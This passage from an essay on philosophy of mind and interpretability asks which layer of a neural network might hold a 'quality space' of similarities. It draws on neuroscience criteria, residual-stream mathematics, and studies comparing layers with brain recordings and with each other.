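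The problem is worse in a transformer. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so unless the addition is large, layers 16 and 17 will have nearly the same similarity table. A peak at layer 16 is then some evidence about that region of the network but very little about layer 16 itself.

The best-matching layer may also depend on which kind of similarity the researcher is studying. Fleming and Shea describe a study in which people judged 118 pictures of objects for similarity in shape, colour, function and other respects. Activity in different parts of the visual cortex matched different judgements. If a network is like this, the layer that best matches judgements of colour may not be the one that best matches judgements of shape, and no single layer would hold the whole quality space.

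A different objection is that a match may exist without making any difference. Paßler and Doerig borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, though nothing about Churchill produced the likeness. They also use an example from Nicholas Shea's work on representation. The number of wiggles in a honeybee's dance varies with the distance to the nectar, so similar dances stand for similar distances. But the bees respond to each dance separately and never compare two dances to work out how far apart two sources of nectar are, so they do not use the relations between dances that an observer can measure.

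Paßler and Doerig argue that a neural structure is a candidate for the quality space only if it shapes behaviour in a way that preserves its relations. Their reason is that researchers know the structure of experience only through behaviour, such as similarity reports. If a structure in the brain mirrors experience but has no orderly influence on those reports, then the reports are no evidence about it, and the match is a coincidence. From this they derive four criteria, which they call sensitivity, organisation, exploitation and contextualisation. They wrote the criteria for brains, so applying them to layers takes some interpretation.

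### Sensitivity and organisation

A structure meets the sensitivity criterion if changes in it affect later processing. Neither the colour nor the position of neurons meets this criterion. Cells in the visual cortex form a map of the visual field, but moving a cell while keeping all its connections would not change its responses or anything that depends on them. In the monkey study, patches of V2 and V4 that prefer different hues lie in the order of the hues, but by this criterion the layout of the patches across the cortex cannot itself be the colour space.

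The counterpart in a layer is the order of the units in its list of numbers, which can be changed without effect if the weights are reordered to match. Distances between hidden states do not depend on that order, so this objection does not apply to them, but they can fail the criterion in another way. In the example of the cars and the apple, suppose the next layer gives zero weight to the first number, the only one in which the two cars differ at the first layer. A researcher would measure a distance of 4 between the two cars, but the rest of the network would process them identically. The researcher can check this by changing the first number and running the remaining layers again, which a neuroscientist cannot easily do with a brain.

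Organisation also requires the effect to be orderly, so that small changes in the structure make small differences and large changes make larger ones. Paßler and Doerig illustrate this with the lanterns of the American Revolution, one if the British came by land and two if by sea. This code is not organised, because one lantern is no more like a land attack than two are. If a lantern's brightness had signalled the size of the army, the code would have been organised, because misjudging the brightness slightly would have made the estimate slightly wrong.

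They use this criterion against integrated information theory, which holds that an experience corresponds to the whole pattern of causes and effects that a system's parts, including inactive ones, could have on one another. Silencing a neuron that is already inactive changes that pattern but not what the brain is doing, so the person's reports would stay the same. Many neural networks also have silent units, because they set negative values to zero. Deleting a unit whose value is zero for a given photograph changes the wiring but not the output for that photograph. The criterion therefore favours hidden states over the wiring diagram. It does little to help choose between layers, because a small change in any layer's state usually makes only a small change in the class scores or token probabilities.

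### Exploitation and the winner-take-all case

The exploitation criterion does more to separate layers. It requires later processes to use the relations within a structure, not just to be able to use them. Paßler and Doerig's main example is an area that holds a good map of colour, in which similar colours produce overlapping activity. Suppose the next stage has a winner-take-all read-out, which responds only to the strongest signal in the map. An observer who records from the map will find orange close to red and far from blue, but after the read-out each colour corresponds to one active cell, and orange differs from red exactly as much as from blue.

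An invented example illustrates the loss. The map has three units, which prefer red, orange and blue. Red produces the activity (1, 0.6, 0), orange produces (0.6, 1, 0) and blue produces (0, 0, 1). The read-out turns these into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

| Pair | Distance in the map | Distance after the read-out |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 0.57 | 1.41 |
| red and blue | 1.54 | 1.41 |
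| orange and blue | 1.54 | 1.41 |

The case is plausible. Paßler and Doerig cite a 2019 proposal by Qasim Zaidi and Bevil Conway that colour processing works this way. If it does, V4 could match colour space better than any other area without being where the similarities have their effect.

An image classifier ends with a winner-take-all step when people use only its highest-scoring class. A photograph with a high score for "truck" and a middling one for "car" gets the same label as one with a high score for "truck" alone. Similarities at the pre-output layer then have no effect on the label as long as the highest-scoring class stays the same. Networks trained to classify also tend to place the classes at equal distances in their late layers. In a language model that picks its next token at random according to the computed probabilities, middling scores do affect the output, since tokens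 with those scores are sometimes picked. So whether the pre-output layer meets the criterion depends on how the scores are used, not on the layer itself.

The honeybee example suggests a stricter reading, on which hardly any layer of a classifier would qualify. Like the bees, a classifier responds to each case separately. It never compares its states for different photographs, and only the researcher uses the distances between them. A brain has to compare its states for different colours to judge whether purple or orange is more like blue. A language model also makes such comparisons when all three words appear in one prompt, because attention works by comparing the states of different tokens. This reading therefore favours relations among the tokens of one prompt, as the instantiated-relations version does.

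### Does a layer's structure fix what it is about?

The fourth criterion, contextualisation, concerns what a structure represents. Paßler and Doerig imagine two neural populations with the same two-dimensional space. In one, the dimensions run from red to green and from blue to yellow, and in the other, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. The geometry alone doesn't determine which is which, and if someone swapped the two populations and rewired their inputs and outputs to suit, each could do the other's job. The surrounding processing determines what each population represents. They conclude that no local area can be the whole basis of an experience.

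For a network, the criterion means that a layer's table of distances does not by itself determine what those distances measure. Two layers could have identical tables and still differ in content because later parts of the network use them differently. In a transformer, even one layer's state could have several contents, since many later parts read from the residual stream. Paßler and Doerig mention the firefly, whose flash signals a mate to other fireflies and a meal to a predator. A quality space would then belong to a layer together with its read-outs, which is a qualified version of the view that no layer holds one.

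Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, offers evidence that structure can determine more than this argument allows. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output unit for each of the ten digits. He then shuffled the output units and, using only the weights leading into them, computed how similar each unit's weights were to those of every other. To test whether these similarities alone could identify which unit stood for which digit, he built a reference table from five networks whose units he knew, and tried all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's units to find the one that fitted it best. For networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the best fit identified every unit correctly. For networks trained without it, accuracy was 38 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing, although both kinds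 recognised digits about equally well.

The result weakens the argument from the two matching spaces. Those spaces are easy to confuse because they are symmetrical, whereas human colour space is asymmetrical. Lässig found that accuracy with two units was no better than chance, since there is only one distance between two points, and that accuracy relative to chance rose as he added units. But the method needed a reference from networks whose units already had known meanings, all trained on the same digits. Paßler and Doerig could reply that this reference supplies the context they say is missing. Lässig also compared the weights of a read-out, not hidden states, so even a perfect score would not show whether a table of hidden states would be as unambiguous.

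### The argument for a middle stage

An older theory gives a reason for choosing a middle stage without measuring any match. The linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed in 1987 that people are conscious only of an intermediate level of processing, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz later developed the idea into a general theory of consciousness. For vision, Jackendoff drew on three levels distinguished by the neuroscientist David Marr. Early processing registers edges and other local changes in the image. Intermediate processing represents the depth and orientation of surfaces as seen from the viewer's position. Late processing represents the shape of whole objects regardless of viewpoint, which helps with recognising them.

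According to this argument, experience resembles only the middle level. People see a chair from the left, partly in shadow, rather than a scatter of disconnected edges or a chair from no particular angle. Jackendoff argued similarly that when people talk silently to themselves, they are aware of the sounds of the words, which lie between the raw acoustic signal and the meaning. Prinz added that an intermediate representation becomes conscious only when the person attends to it. V4 fits the theory well because it comes after V1 and before the areas that recognise objects.

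Its critics mostly dispute the upper limit. The philosopher Susanna Siegel argues that a forest looks different to someone who has learned to recognise pine trees, even if the colours and shapes are the same. Tim Bayne appeals to associative agnosia, in which people can see and even copy a drawing but cannot tell what it shows. If their experience differs from that of someone who recognises the object, experience seems to include more than the intermediate level. Prinz can answer that recognition changes what people attend to, or which images and feelings come with it, and that this explains the difference. An experiment seems unlikely to settle the matter, because both sides agree on what the patients can do.

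The theory gives less support to a middle layer in a network than its name suggests. "Intermediate" refers to a kind of content, the scene from a point of view, and not to a position halfway through the processing. In an image network, the layers that hold such content might lie at 30 per cent depth or at 80, so one would have to look for them. A text-only language model has no viewpoint and receives no sound, so it is unclear what would count as its intermediate level. The argument also starts from evidence about how things look to people, and there is no comparable evidence for networks.

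### Matching network layers to human brains

Many researchers have compared layers with brain recordings directly, without addressing the philosophical questions. In 2019 Grossman and colleagues used electrodes in the brains of 33 patients to compare how face-selective areas and a face-recognition network arrange pictures of faces. The arrangement in the brain areas matched the one in the network's middle layers, but not the one in its late layers, which separate one person from another. The match also disappeared when the researchers gave the network altered pictures that still showed the same people. They took these results to suggest that the brain areas help people perceive how a face looks in a picture, not whose face it is.

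*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025. The middle layers of language models, which often do better than final ones on language tasks, also generally match brain activity most closely. One study of models that read text with one component and write it with another found no case in which the final layer matched best, and another found the best match in the middle layers of every model it tested. One explanation is that a model first combines words into richer representations and then specialises in predicting the next word, and that the combining stage is more brain-like.

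The best-matching depth varies between models. Among models that predict text from left to right, the LLaMA family matched the brain best in fairly early layers, and the OPT family about three-quarters of the way through. In Whisper, a speech model, the match improved steadily with depth, though the researchers used only the half that takes in sound. In video models, the match worsened with depth. López-Cardona and colleagues warn that the studies differ so much in data and method that the effect of depth is a qualitative pattern rather than a law.

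Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found a different pattern. Parra compared 19 text models with the brain activity of six adults who had each read 243 short sentences. Every model that sees the words on both sides of a gap matched best in its final layers. So did most of the models that predict the next word, though a few of these peaked in the middle. An OPT model had the highest score, 0.65. Three control models with a similar design, trained on proteins instead of text, showed no match, so the effect seems to depend on language.

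Single sentences may make different demands from the long stories that many other studies used. For the next-word models, Parra averaged the states of all the words in a sentence, which could also move the peak. With six participants, the result is too weak to overturn the general trend, but it shows that the trend depends on choices unrelated to which layer might hold a quality space.

A more basic reason not to rely on either pattern is that Parra's main analysis and 22 of the 25 studies in the review use an encoding model, a linear formula fitted to predict each voxel's activity from a layer's hidden states. The formula can give more weight to some numbers in the state than to others, which changes the distances. In the example of the cars and the apple, multiplying the second number at the first layer by five reproduces the distances at the next layer exactly. An encoding model could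 therefore give both layers the same score, even though they order the photographs differently. A high score shows that the information is there in a simple form, much as the colours were there in V1, but not that the layer arranges things as the brain does. Parra did add measures that compare distances, including CKA, but only for the model with the highest score.

A match with a human brain is also the wrong kind of evidence about a network's quality space. In Brouwer and Heeger's colour experiment, the brain and the colour space both belonged to humans. When a layer of a language model matches a human language area, the comparison is between the model's similarities and a human's. The layer may be a good model of that stage of human processing even if what the network treats as similar differs greatly from what humans treat as similar. An equivalent comparison for a network would compare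 a layer with what the network itself treats as similar.

A 2022 study by Sexton and Love comes closer to testing use. They took recordings from people looking at pictures, translated them into the format of a given layer of an image classifier, and ran the remaining layers on the result. They reasoned that if the layer corresponds to the brain area, the network should still recognise the object. Earlier studies, which looked for the best match, had paired early brain areas with early layers and late areas with late layers. In the new test, every area along the main pathway for recognising objects, including the earliest visual areas, corresponded best to the later layers. Sexton and Love suggested that later areas send information about objects back to the earlier ones. But the test was whether the network named the object correctly, and a layer can pass it without preserving any similarities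 beyond those that separate the classes.

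## What follows from a network's architecture alone

Some facts about depth follow from how a network's layers connect, regardless of its weights or the inputs chosen. The architecture limits which differences between inputs can reach a given layer, but it puts almost no limit on how far apart that layer places the inputs it still distinguishes.

### Differences can only disappear

In the simplest image classifiers, each layer's state depends only on the state of the layer before it, so two photographs that produce the same state at layer 3 also produce the same state at every later layer and get the same scores. Any two photographs that get different scores must therefore produce different states at every layer, though a layer may also distinguish photographs that get the same scores. On Rosenthal's criterion, the network's discriminations are those made at the output.

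In practice, the late layers of image classifiers lose a great deal of information about the picture. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made "model metamers" by adjusting random noise until its states at one stage of a network almost matched those of a natural picture. A metamer made for an early stage also matched the original at all later stages, but one made for a late stage generally did not match it at earlier stages. People could usually recognise the early metamers, but many of the late ones looked like noise to them, although the network still classified them like the original. This happened in all ten image networks tested. The matches were very close but not exact, so these are cases of near-merging.

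In a transformer, the rule holds for the states of all tokens together but doesn't necessarily hold for a single token's state, because that state depends on the states of other tokens at the layer before. The prompts "red apple" and "green apple" start with identical states for "apple". The first layer's attention then brings in information from the preceding word, which makes the two states different. A researcher who records only the noun's state will find that a later layer separates prompts that an earlier one merged, even though the states of "red" and "green" differed from the start.

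Exact merging hardly ever happens in a language model anyway. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost certainly give different final states at the last token. The proof has three steps:

1. The final state depends on the weights through a very smooth kind of function, called real-analytic. The distance between two prompts' final states is then either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them.
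2. For any two prompts, some choice of weights separates them, which rules out the first possibility. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability zero of merging the two.
3. A step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot squeeze the spread of possible weights onto that thin set, so training does not create mergers either.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so rounding the weights or states could invalidate its conclusion. But Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distances between prompts' states grew with depth.

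If a layer distinguishes two prompts whenever its states for them differ, then every layer of a language model distinguishes all prompts. In that case, we cannot use Rosenthal's criterion to choose between layers without a threshold for how large the difference must be.

A similar rule holds when the processing is noisy. If each layer's state depends only on the previous layer's state plus some randomness, later layers cannot carry more information about the input than earlier ones. This is the data-processing inequality. An observer with access to layer 3 could simulate layer 4, noise included, and do as well as an observer who saw layer 4 itself. The best possible accuracy at telling two stimuli apart therefore stays the same or falls with depth.

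### Distances can change in any order

Take three inputs with two numbers each, *a* = (0, 0), *b* = (1, 0) and *c* = (0, 3). Layer 1 multiplies the first number by 5, and layer 2 drops the second number.

| Pair | Distance at the input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| *a* and *c* | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| *b* and *c* | 3.16 | 5.83 | 5 |

The nearest neighbour of *a* is *b* at the input but *c* after layer 1, even though layer 1 loses no information, since dividing by 5 would restore the input exactly. The rank correlation with the input table is 0.5 after layer 1 and 0 after layer 2. Only layer 2 merges a pair, permanently combining *a* and *c*, so the rule about merging does not cover the change of order at layer 1.

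Counting just noticeable differences (JNDs) gives different results. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects both numbers at the input and passes through the layers along with the signal. Layer 1 multiplies the noise in the first number by 5 too, so in units of that noise, *a* and *b* are still 1 apart, *a* and *c* 3 apart, and *b* and *c* 3.16 apart, just as they were at the input. After layer 2, these distances are 1, 0 and 1.

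Stretching alone does not change how well an ideal observer could tell the inputs apart. Only a loss of information does, and such losses accumulate towards the output. This gives a supporter of Rosenthal's measure an architectural reason to read the quality space from the end of the network, where all the losses are included.

The result depends on where the noise enters. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) use a formula that links a layer to discrimination thresholds. For an image x and a small change in direction u, the threshold T of any observer who relies on that layer satisfies

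T(u; x) ≥ β · √( uᵀ J⁻¹ u )

where β is a constant that depends on the amount of noise and J, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the layer's response changes as the image changes. Berardino and colleagues assumed fresh, equal noise on every unit of the layer under study. With that assumption, layer 1 in the example makes changes in the first number five times easier to detect than changes in the second, whereas at the input they were equally easy.

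An ordinary classifier has no noise, so researchers have to add it. Adding it separately at each layer gives each layer its own thresholds. Berardino and colleagues used this method to compare six layers of VGG16, an object-recognition network, with human perception. For each layer, they computed which changes to a photograph should be most and least noticeable, then had ten people try to detect them. The early layers predicted people's sensitivity better than the deeper ones. This result is evidence about human vision, but the network itself has no such thresholds without the added noise.

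### The same function with different similarities

The example also shows that two networks can give the same output for every input but differ in which inputs are closer together in their hidden layers. One network leaves its input unchanged in the hidden layer and then adds the two numbers. Another multiplies the first number by 5 in the hidden layer, divides it by 5 in the read-out, and then adds. Both give 0 for *a*, 1 for *b* and 3 for *c*, and they match on every other input. But *a* is closer to *b* in the first network's hidden layer and closer to *c* in the second's.

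Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends. They studied networks with one hidden layer and no non-linear steps, where the output is W₂W₁x for an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q and its inverse cancel. The hidden similarity table does change, from

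XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X

where the columns of X are the inputs. If Q is a rotation, QᵀQ is the identity matrix and the table stays the same. If Q stretches some directions more than others, the table changes. In one demonstration, a network learned to place items in a hierarchy, and Braun and colleagues chose hidden states for the items that together drew the outline of an elephant. The network still solved the task perfectly.

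They then moved step by step through networks that compute the same function and compared the hidden states using representational similarity analysis (RSA). The scores fluctuated unpredictably. A low RSA score between two hidden layers is therefore no evidence that the networks do different things, and a high score is weak evidence that they do the same thing.

The freedom shrinks if the network must also keep its weights or hidden states small. Among all the networks of this type that solve a task, those with the smallest total of squared weights share a single similarity table. Those that minimise the squared hidden states plus the squared read-out weights also share one, but it usually differs from the first. In the hierarchy task, minimising hidden states gave a table that followed the hierarchy, while minimising weights gave one that also reflected similarities among the inputs. The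 two tables agree when the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable. Otherwise, settling on one table requires choosing which quantity to minimise.

Braun and colleagues also asked which practical demands would push a network towards one similarity table. Robustness to noise in the weights does, because it favours networks that minimise the size of their hidden states and read-out weights. Accuracy on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not, since networks with almost any hidden table can be as good as possible on both. Because a brain's synapses fluctuate, it may be under more pressure to settle on a particular similarity structure than a trained network whose weights stay fixed. Training may still favour small weights, which Braun and colleagues mention as a possible reason why real networks converge on similar structures. Their mathematics describes which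 solutions exist, but not which ones training finds.

Networks with non-linear steps have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered it so that its hidden states for 1,024 digits formed a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any digit in the training set. They also used changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding hidden units that no later step uses. Paßler and Doerig could dismiss those extra units because changes in them don't affect later processing, but the stretched number in the small example is harder to dismiss because the read-out uses it and any change to it alters the output.

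On Rosenthal's version of the theory, two networks with the same outputs have the same quality space, and their hidden layers are two ways of realising it. On Clark's version, relations among inner states define the space, so the two networks could have different quality spaces. But evidence drawn only from the networks' existing outputs would be identical for both.

Quine's test, which Clark adopts for animals, could detect the difference. Suppose a researcher adds an output unit that reads the hidden layer, sets all the unit's weights to zero, and trains it for one step to respond to *a*. The step makes the weights a multiple of the hidden state for *a*, so the unit's response to *b* is proportional to the dot product of the two hidden states. The test therefore measures similarities in the hidden layer. In a deeper network, though, it would measure similarities in whichever layer the researcher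 connected the unit to, so we can't use it to choose the layer.

Transformers have less of this freedom. They normalise each state before using it, often with RMSNorm, which divides the state by its root-mean-square size. *ARO* (2026) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) both describe how to rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing such a model's function. All layers must share the same rotation because they add their results to the same running sum. The second paper also allows one common scale factor. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve every cosine and the order of all distances, so they don't change a layer's similarity structure.

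A stretch at a single layer would not work, because later layers would receive the stretched state directly. This rules out one way of producing arbitrary tables. Two transformers with the same outputs might still have different tables, because they could reach those outputs through different intermediate steps.

### What never reaches the output

The pre-output layer is appealing because a simple read-out follows it, but this read-out also discards differences. In an image classifier with 2,048 numbers in its pre-output layer and 1,000 classes, the matrix that turns these numbers into scores can preserve at most 1,000 independent directions. Two photographs can differ by any amount along the other directions, of which there are at least 1,048, and still get exactly the same scores. This is common because classifiers typically have many more features than classes, as *Neural (Tangent Kernel)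 Collapse* (2023) notes.

The softmax function loses another direction, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For instance, scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same probabilities as scores of 11, 12 and 13. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training therefore doesn't push the classifier to link that constant to anything in the picture. In the example, the probabilities depend on at most 999 of the 2,048 directions.

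These lost differences can be large and meaningful. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a paper on detecting pictures unlike anything in a classifier's training set, describes an earlier demonstration. Researchers altered a picture drastically but kept the change in its pre-output state within the directions that the scores ignore. The altered picture looked like nothing in the training data, but the classifier remained confident in its answer.

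Wang and colleagues also report a detector that compares the length of a whole state with the length of the part that affects the class scores. With a classifier trained on ordinary objects, it scored 95.5 at separating pictures of textures from normal pictures, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. So the pre-output layer contains information the read-out doesn't use, which marks these pictures as unusual.

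Anyone who prefers the pre-output layer because it holds the differences a classifier acts on should measure distances after the read-out. Two photographs would then count as similar if they receive similar scores. This is a reasonable measure of what the classifier distinguishes, but it places the quality space in the output rather than in a layer. Training also often draws pictures of the same class together in late layers, so even the differences between them that the read-out preserves may be small.

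Language models lose much less in the final matrix, because their vocabularies contain far more tokens than there are numbers in a state. For Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix has 4,096 columns and many times as many rows, so it need not discard any direction. The final normalisation still removes the length of the state. For example, the states (1, 2) and (2, 4) are 2.24 apart but lead to identical probabilities. Cosine is therefore a better measure than Euclidean distance at this layer. Length matters at earlier layers, because it is harder for later layers to change the direction of a longer state.

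*What do your logits know?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Their final scores could often be used to predict features the question had not asked about, such as the number or colour of background objects. The two highest scores revealed little, but a moderately larger set revealed much more. This weakens the objection that the output step discards too much information, at least for models that use the whole set of probabilities to choose a token at random.

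### Later words never read the last state

A text-generating transformer also raises a different problem for the pre-output layer. Attention compares a token with earlier ones by means of three vectors, which the model computes by multiplying a token's state by learned matrices. The query comes from the current token, the key of each earlier token determines how well that token matches the query, and the value contains the information it passes on. In the notation of the residual stream, for a current token t and an earlier token s, layer ℓ computes

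query = W_Q · h_t(ℓ−1), key = W_K · h_s(ℓ−1), value = W_V · h_s(ℓ−1)

leaving out the normalisation. The first layer reads states h(0) and the 32nd reads states h(31). No layer ever reads h(32), the pre-output state of an earlier token. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, describe this as a limitation, since the model has already computed its most processed version of the past and cannot use it.

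The pre-output state of the latest token affects what follows only by determining which token the model produces next. That token then enters the network at the bottom like any other. The pre-output states of earlier tokens in a prompt have no effect on the model's answer. If a researcher asks a model whether red or green is more like orange and compares the pre-output states of the three colour words, the distances between them cannot have contributed to the answer. Distances at lower layers could have, because the model uses those states when it processes later tokens. If a quality space has to consist of relations that later processing uses, this is a strong argument against reading it from the pre-output states of words inside a prompt.

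The layer just below is not necessarily the right one. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how much models depend on the states of earlier tokens at each depth. They asked models for the capitals of countries and, at a chosen layer, replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length. The models answered as well as usual when they did this at a layer in roughly the top 30 per cent, but accuracy fell almost to chance at lower layers.

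In another version, they replaced the state of the word "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt. The model answered "Paris" if they made the replacement before a certain layer, but still answered "Rome" if they made it in the top third of the layers. By then, the later tokens had apparently already collected the information about the country.

For a question like this, the similarities between country names could influence the answer only through the lower two-thirds of the model. This is a reason to prefer those layers, and it doesn't depend on any match with human judgements. But the boundary varied with the task and the model. In simple arithmetic, random vectors were harmless only in the top tenth of the layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. On questions about a passage of text, one of the three models, Mistral-7B, remained sensitive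 almost to the last layer. The test can identify a range of layers for a given task, but it does not show that any one layer matters in every case.

Fan and colleagues give another reason why the relevant layer may change. They had a transformer work out the final position after a list of 100 moves on a small grid. A transformer could update the position after each move, but each update would have to happen one layer higher than the last, because a token has access only to the lower-layer states of earlier tokens. The network they tested was right 68 per cent of the time. If it had solved the task by updating step by step, the grid position would have been represented at a different layer after each move.

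The Feedback Transformer lets later tokens read a weighted sum of all the layers' states for each earlier token, with weights learned in training. It solved the task perfectly. Because the sum includes the pre-output state, that state reaches later tokens, and the architecture itself gives a reason to think a combination of layers could hold the quality space. Standard transformers have no such sum.

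How much this affects a layer's similarities depends on what the states below the last layer contain. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations for why a model's states at one token hold information that it uses at later tokens. On the pre-caching account, the model computes some things at the current token because they will help later, even though they don't help to predict the next word. On the breadcrumbs account, whatever helps to predict the next word also happens to help later.

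If pre-caching is common, intermediate states will contain distinctions that the pre-output state need not keep, because that state affects only the immediate prediction. Wu and colleagues tested for pre-caching by training models in which errors at later tokens could not influence the computation at earlier ones. They found clear evidence of it in an artificial task. In ordinary language modelling the results fitted the breadcrumbs hypothesis better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

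*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also found that, in the language model Gemma 2, the features most associated with pre-caching contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places further ahead. So in models like these, the difference in purpose between the last state and the ones below it may be smaller than the architecture allows.

### What "a layer" refers to in a residual stream

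Since every transformer layer adds to a running sum, the similarity at one layer includes the contributions of all the layers before it. Let u(0) be a token's starting state and u(k) whatever layer k adds, from attention and the feed-forward network together. Then h(ℓ) = u(0) + u(1) + … + u(ℓ), and the dot product of the states for two inputs x and y is

h_x(ℓ) · h_y(ℓ) = Σ_j Σ_k u_x(j) · u_y(k), with j and k running from 0 to ℓ

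At layer 32 this sum has 33 × 33 = 1,089 terms. In 33 of them, both vectors come from the same layer (or both are starting states). The other 1,056 compare what one layer wrote for x with what a different layer wrote for y.

Those cross terms can contribute more to the dot product than the other terms. Suppose x starts as (2, 0) and y as (0, 2), so that their dot product is 0, and layer 1 adds (0, 1) to both. The states become (2, 1) and (0, 3), with a dot product of 3. The dot product of the two additions accounts for 1 of that 3, and the dot product of the addition to x with the starting state of y accounts for the other 2. The new similarity therefore depends as much on where y started as on what layer 1 added.

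A table for "layer 16" can therefore compare either the running sums after layer 16, which include everything so far, or only what layer 16 adds. Tables usually compare the running sums. The rule that merged inputs stay merged applies to the running sums, provided all tokens are included, but not to the additions. Layer 16 might add the same vector for two prompts even though their running sums still differ. Feather and colleagues faced the same issue in image networks with residual connections, and they made metamers only at stages where all the branches had rejoined.

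A difference that reaches the stream can also disappear later. According to Elhage and colleagues, information stays in the stream unless another layer removes it. They found hints that some units and attention heads remove information by writing the negative of what an earlier layer wrote, which appears in the formula as large negative cross terms.

The pre-output state is already an equally weighted sum of everything the layers have written, so combining them with other weights needs a reason from outside the architecture. A plain average of all the layers' tables favours the early layers. If the entries are dot products, the comparison between two starting states appears in all 32 of the tables after layers 1 to 32, while the comparison between what layer 32 wrote for each input appears in only one.

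Even a single layer offers several places to measure. The state between the attention and feed-forward steps is as much a part of the residual stream as the state after both. Counting the starting state, Llama-3.1-8B has 65 of these states for each token, but researchers usually record only 33, the starting state and the state after each layer.

Attention compares tokens in yet another way. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues point out that a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream. The dot product of the query for token t and the key for token s, each computed with its own matrix, determines how strongly t attends to s. The model compares the words of a prompt through these scores. Two words can have a high cosine in the full state and a low score in a given head, or the reverse, so a table of cosines between whole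 states need not rank pairs of words in the same order as any head does.

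## How similarity structure changes from the first layer to the last

A network's architecture allows almost any order of distances between inputs at a given layer, so only measurements on trained networks can show which orders training tends to produce. Researchers can check which inputs are neighbours at a layer and compare the result with other layers or with the training labels, without asking people which things seem alike.

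### From light and dark pictures to kinds of object

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, followed 90,000 photographs through ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and covered 300 categories with 300 pictures each. For every picture, they found the 30 nearest neighbours at each layer by Euclidean distance and counted how many shared the picture's label:

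label overlap(ℓ) = average over all pictures of (neighbours at layer ℓ with the same label) / 30

Neighbours picked at random would score about 0.003. Without using the labels, Doimo and colleagues also looked for clusters, which are regions where many hidden states lie close together.

| Layer | Depth | How the photographs group |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0% | Two large clusters, roughly light pictures and dark pictures |
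| 34 | 22% | A single cluster with very plain pictures at its centre |
| 97 | 64% | Two large clusters, one mostly animals and the other mostly artefacts |
| 142 | 93% | The same two clusters, holding 97 per cent of the pictures |
| 148 | 97% | Many smaller clusters, such as insects, birds, ships and buildings |
| Last | 100% | Roughly one cluster for each category |

At the input, pictures cluster by pixel brightness, which doesn't help to name the objects in them. By layer 34 those clusters have disappeared, and a few plain pictures, such as dots or blobs on an even background, are near neighbours of most of the others. One of these plain pictures was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs. A small distance between two pictures at this layer may therefore reflect how plain one of them is more than how similar they are.

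Categories appear late and quickly. Label overlap was 0.10 at layer 142 but reached 0.72 by the end. Up to layer 142, a picture had almost none of the neighbours it would have at the output. In the middle of the network, replacing half of a picture's neighbours took 20 to 30 layers, but just after layer 142 a single layer replaced nearly half. The other ResNet networks tested showed the same late jump, as did those from the VGG family.

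How sudden the change looks depends on the measure. Linear CKA between each layer and the output rises steadily from the early layers of the same network. Doimo and colleagues explain that CKA is sensitive to broad divisions, such as animals against artefacts, which form well before the end, while their own measure rises only when a picture's closest neighbours are the right ones. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs also jumped late. A quality space includes both close neighbours and broad divisions, since orange is next to red and both are far from blue, so neither measure alone can show at which layer the space appears.

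The change across layers also depends on the kind of picture. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the categories emerged more gradually. Handwritten digits that share a label are already close together in their raw pixels, and the overlap was 0.78 at the input. The layers of the small CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier might therefore differ less from one another than those of ResNet152. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* repeats the account of ResNet152 in nearly the same words, so it is not independent evidence.

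In the last layer, some category clusters were closer together than others. Doimo and colleagues drew a family tree of the animal clusters, joining two clusters early if the states between them were dense. Mammals separated from other animals, dogs formed a branch, and similar breeds sat close together. The training labels contain no such groupings, because they mark categories only as different from one another. If the last layer of a classifier always had this structure, it would be a natural candidate for a quality space of objects.

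### Training runs differ most in the late layers

A number called the random seed determines the random weights a network starts training with. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer and colleagues, 2020) compared image networks that differed only in this seed. The networks' similarity tables differed considerably, about as much as those of networks trained on different kinds of pictures. The result held across several architectures, training sets and distance measures.

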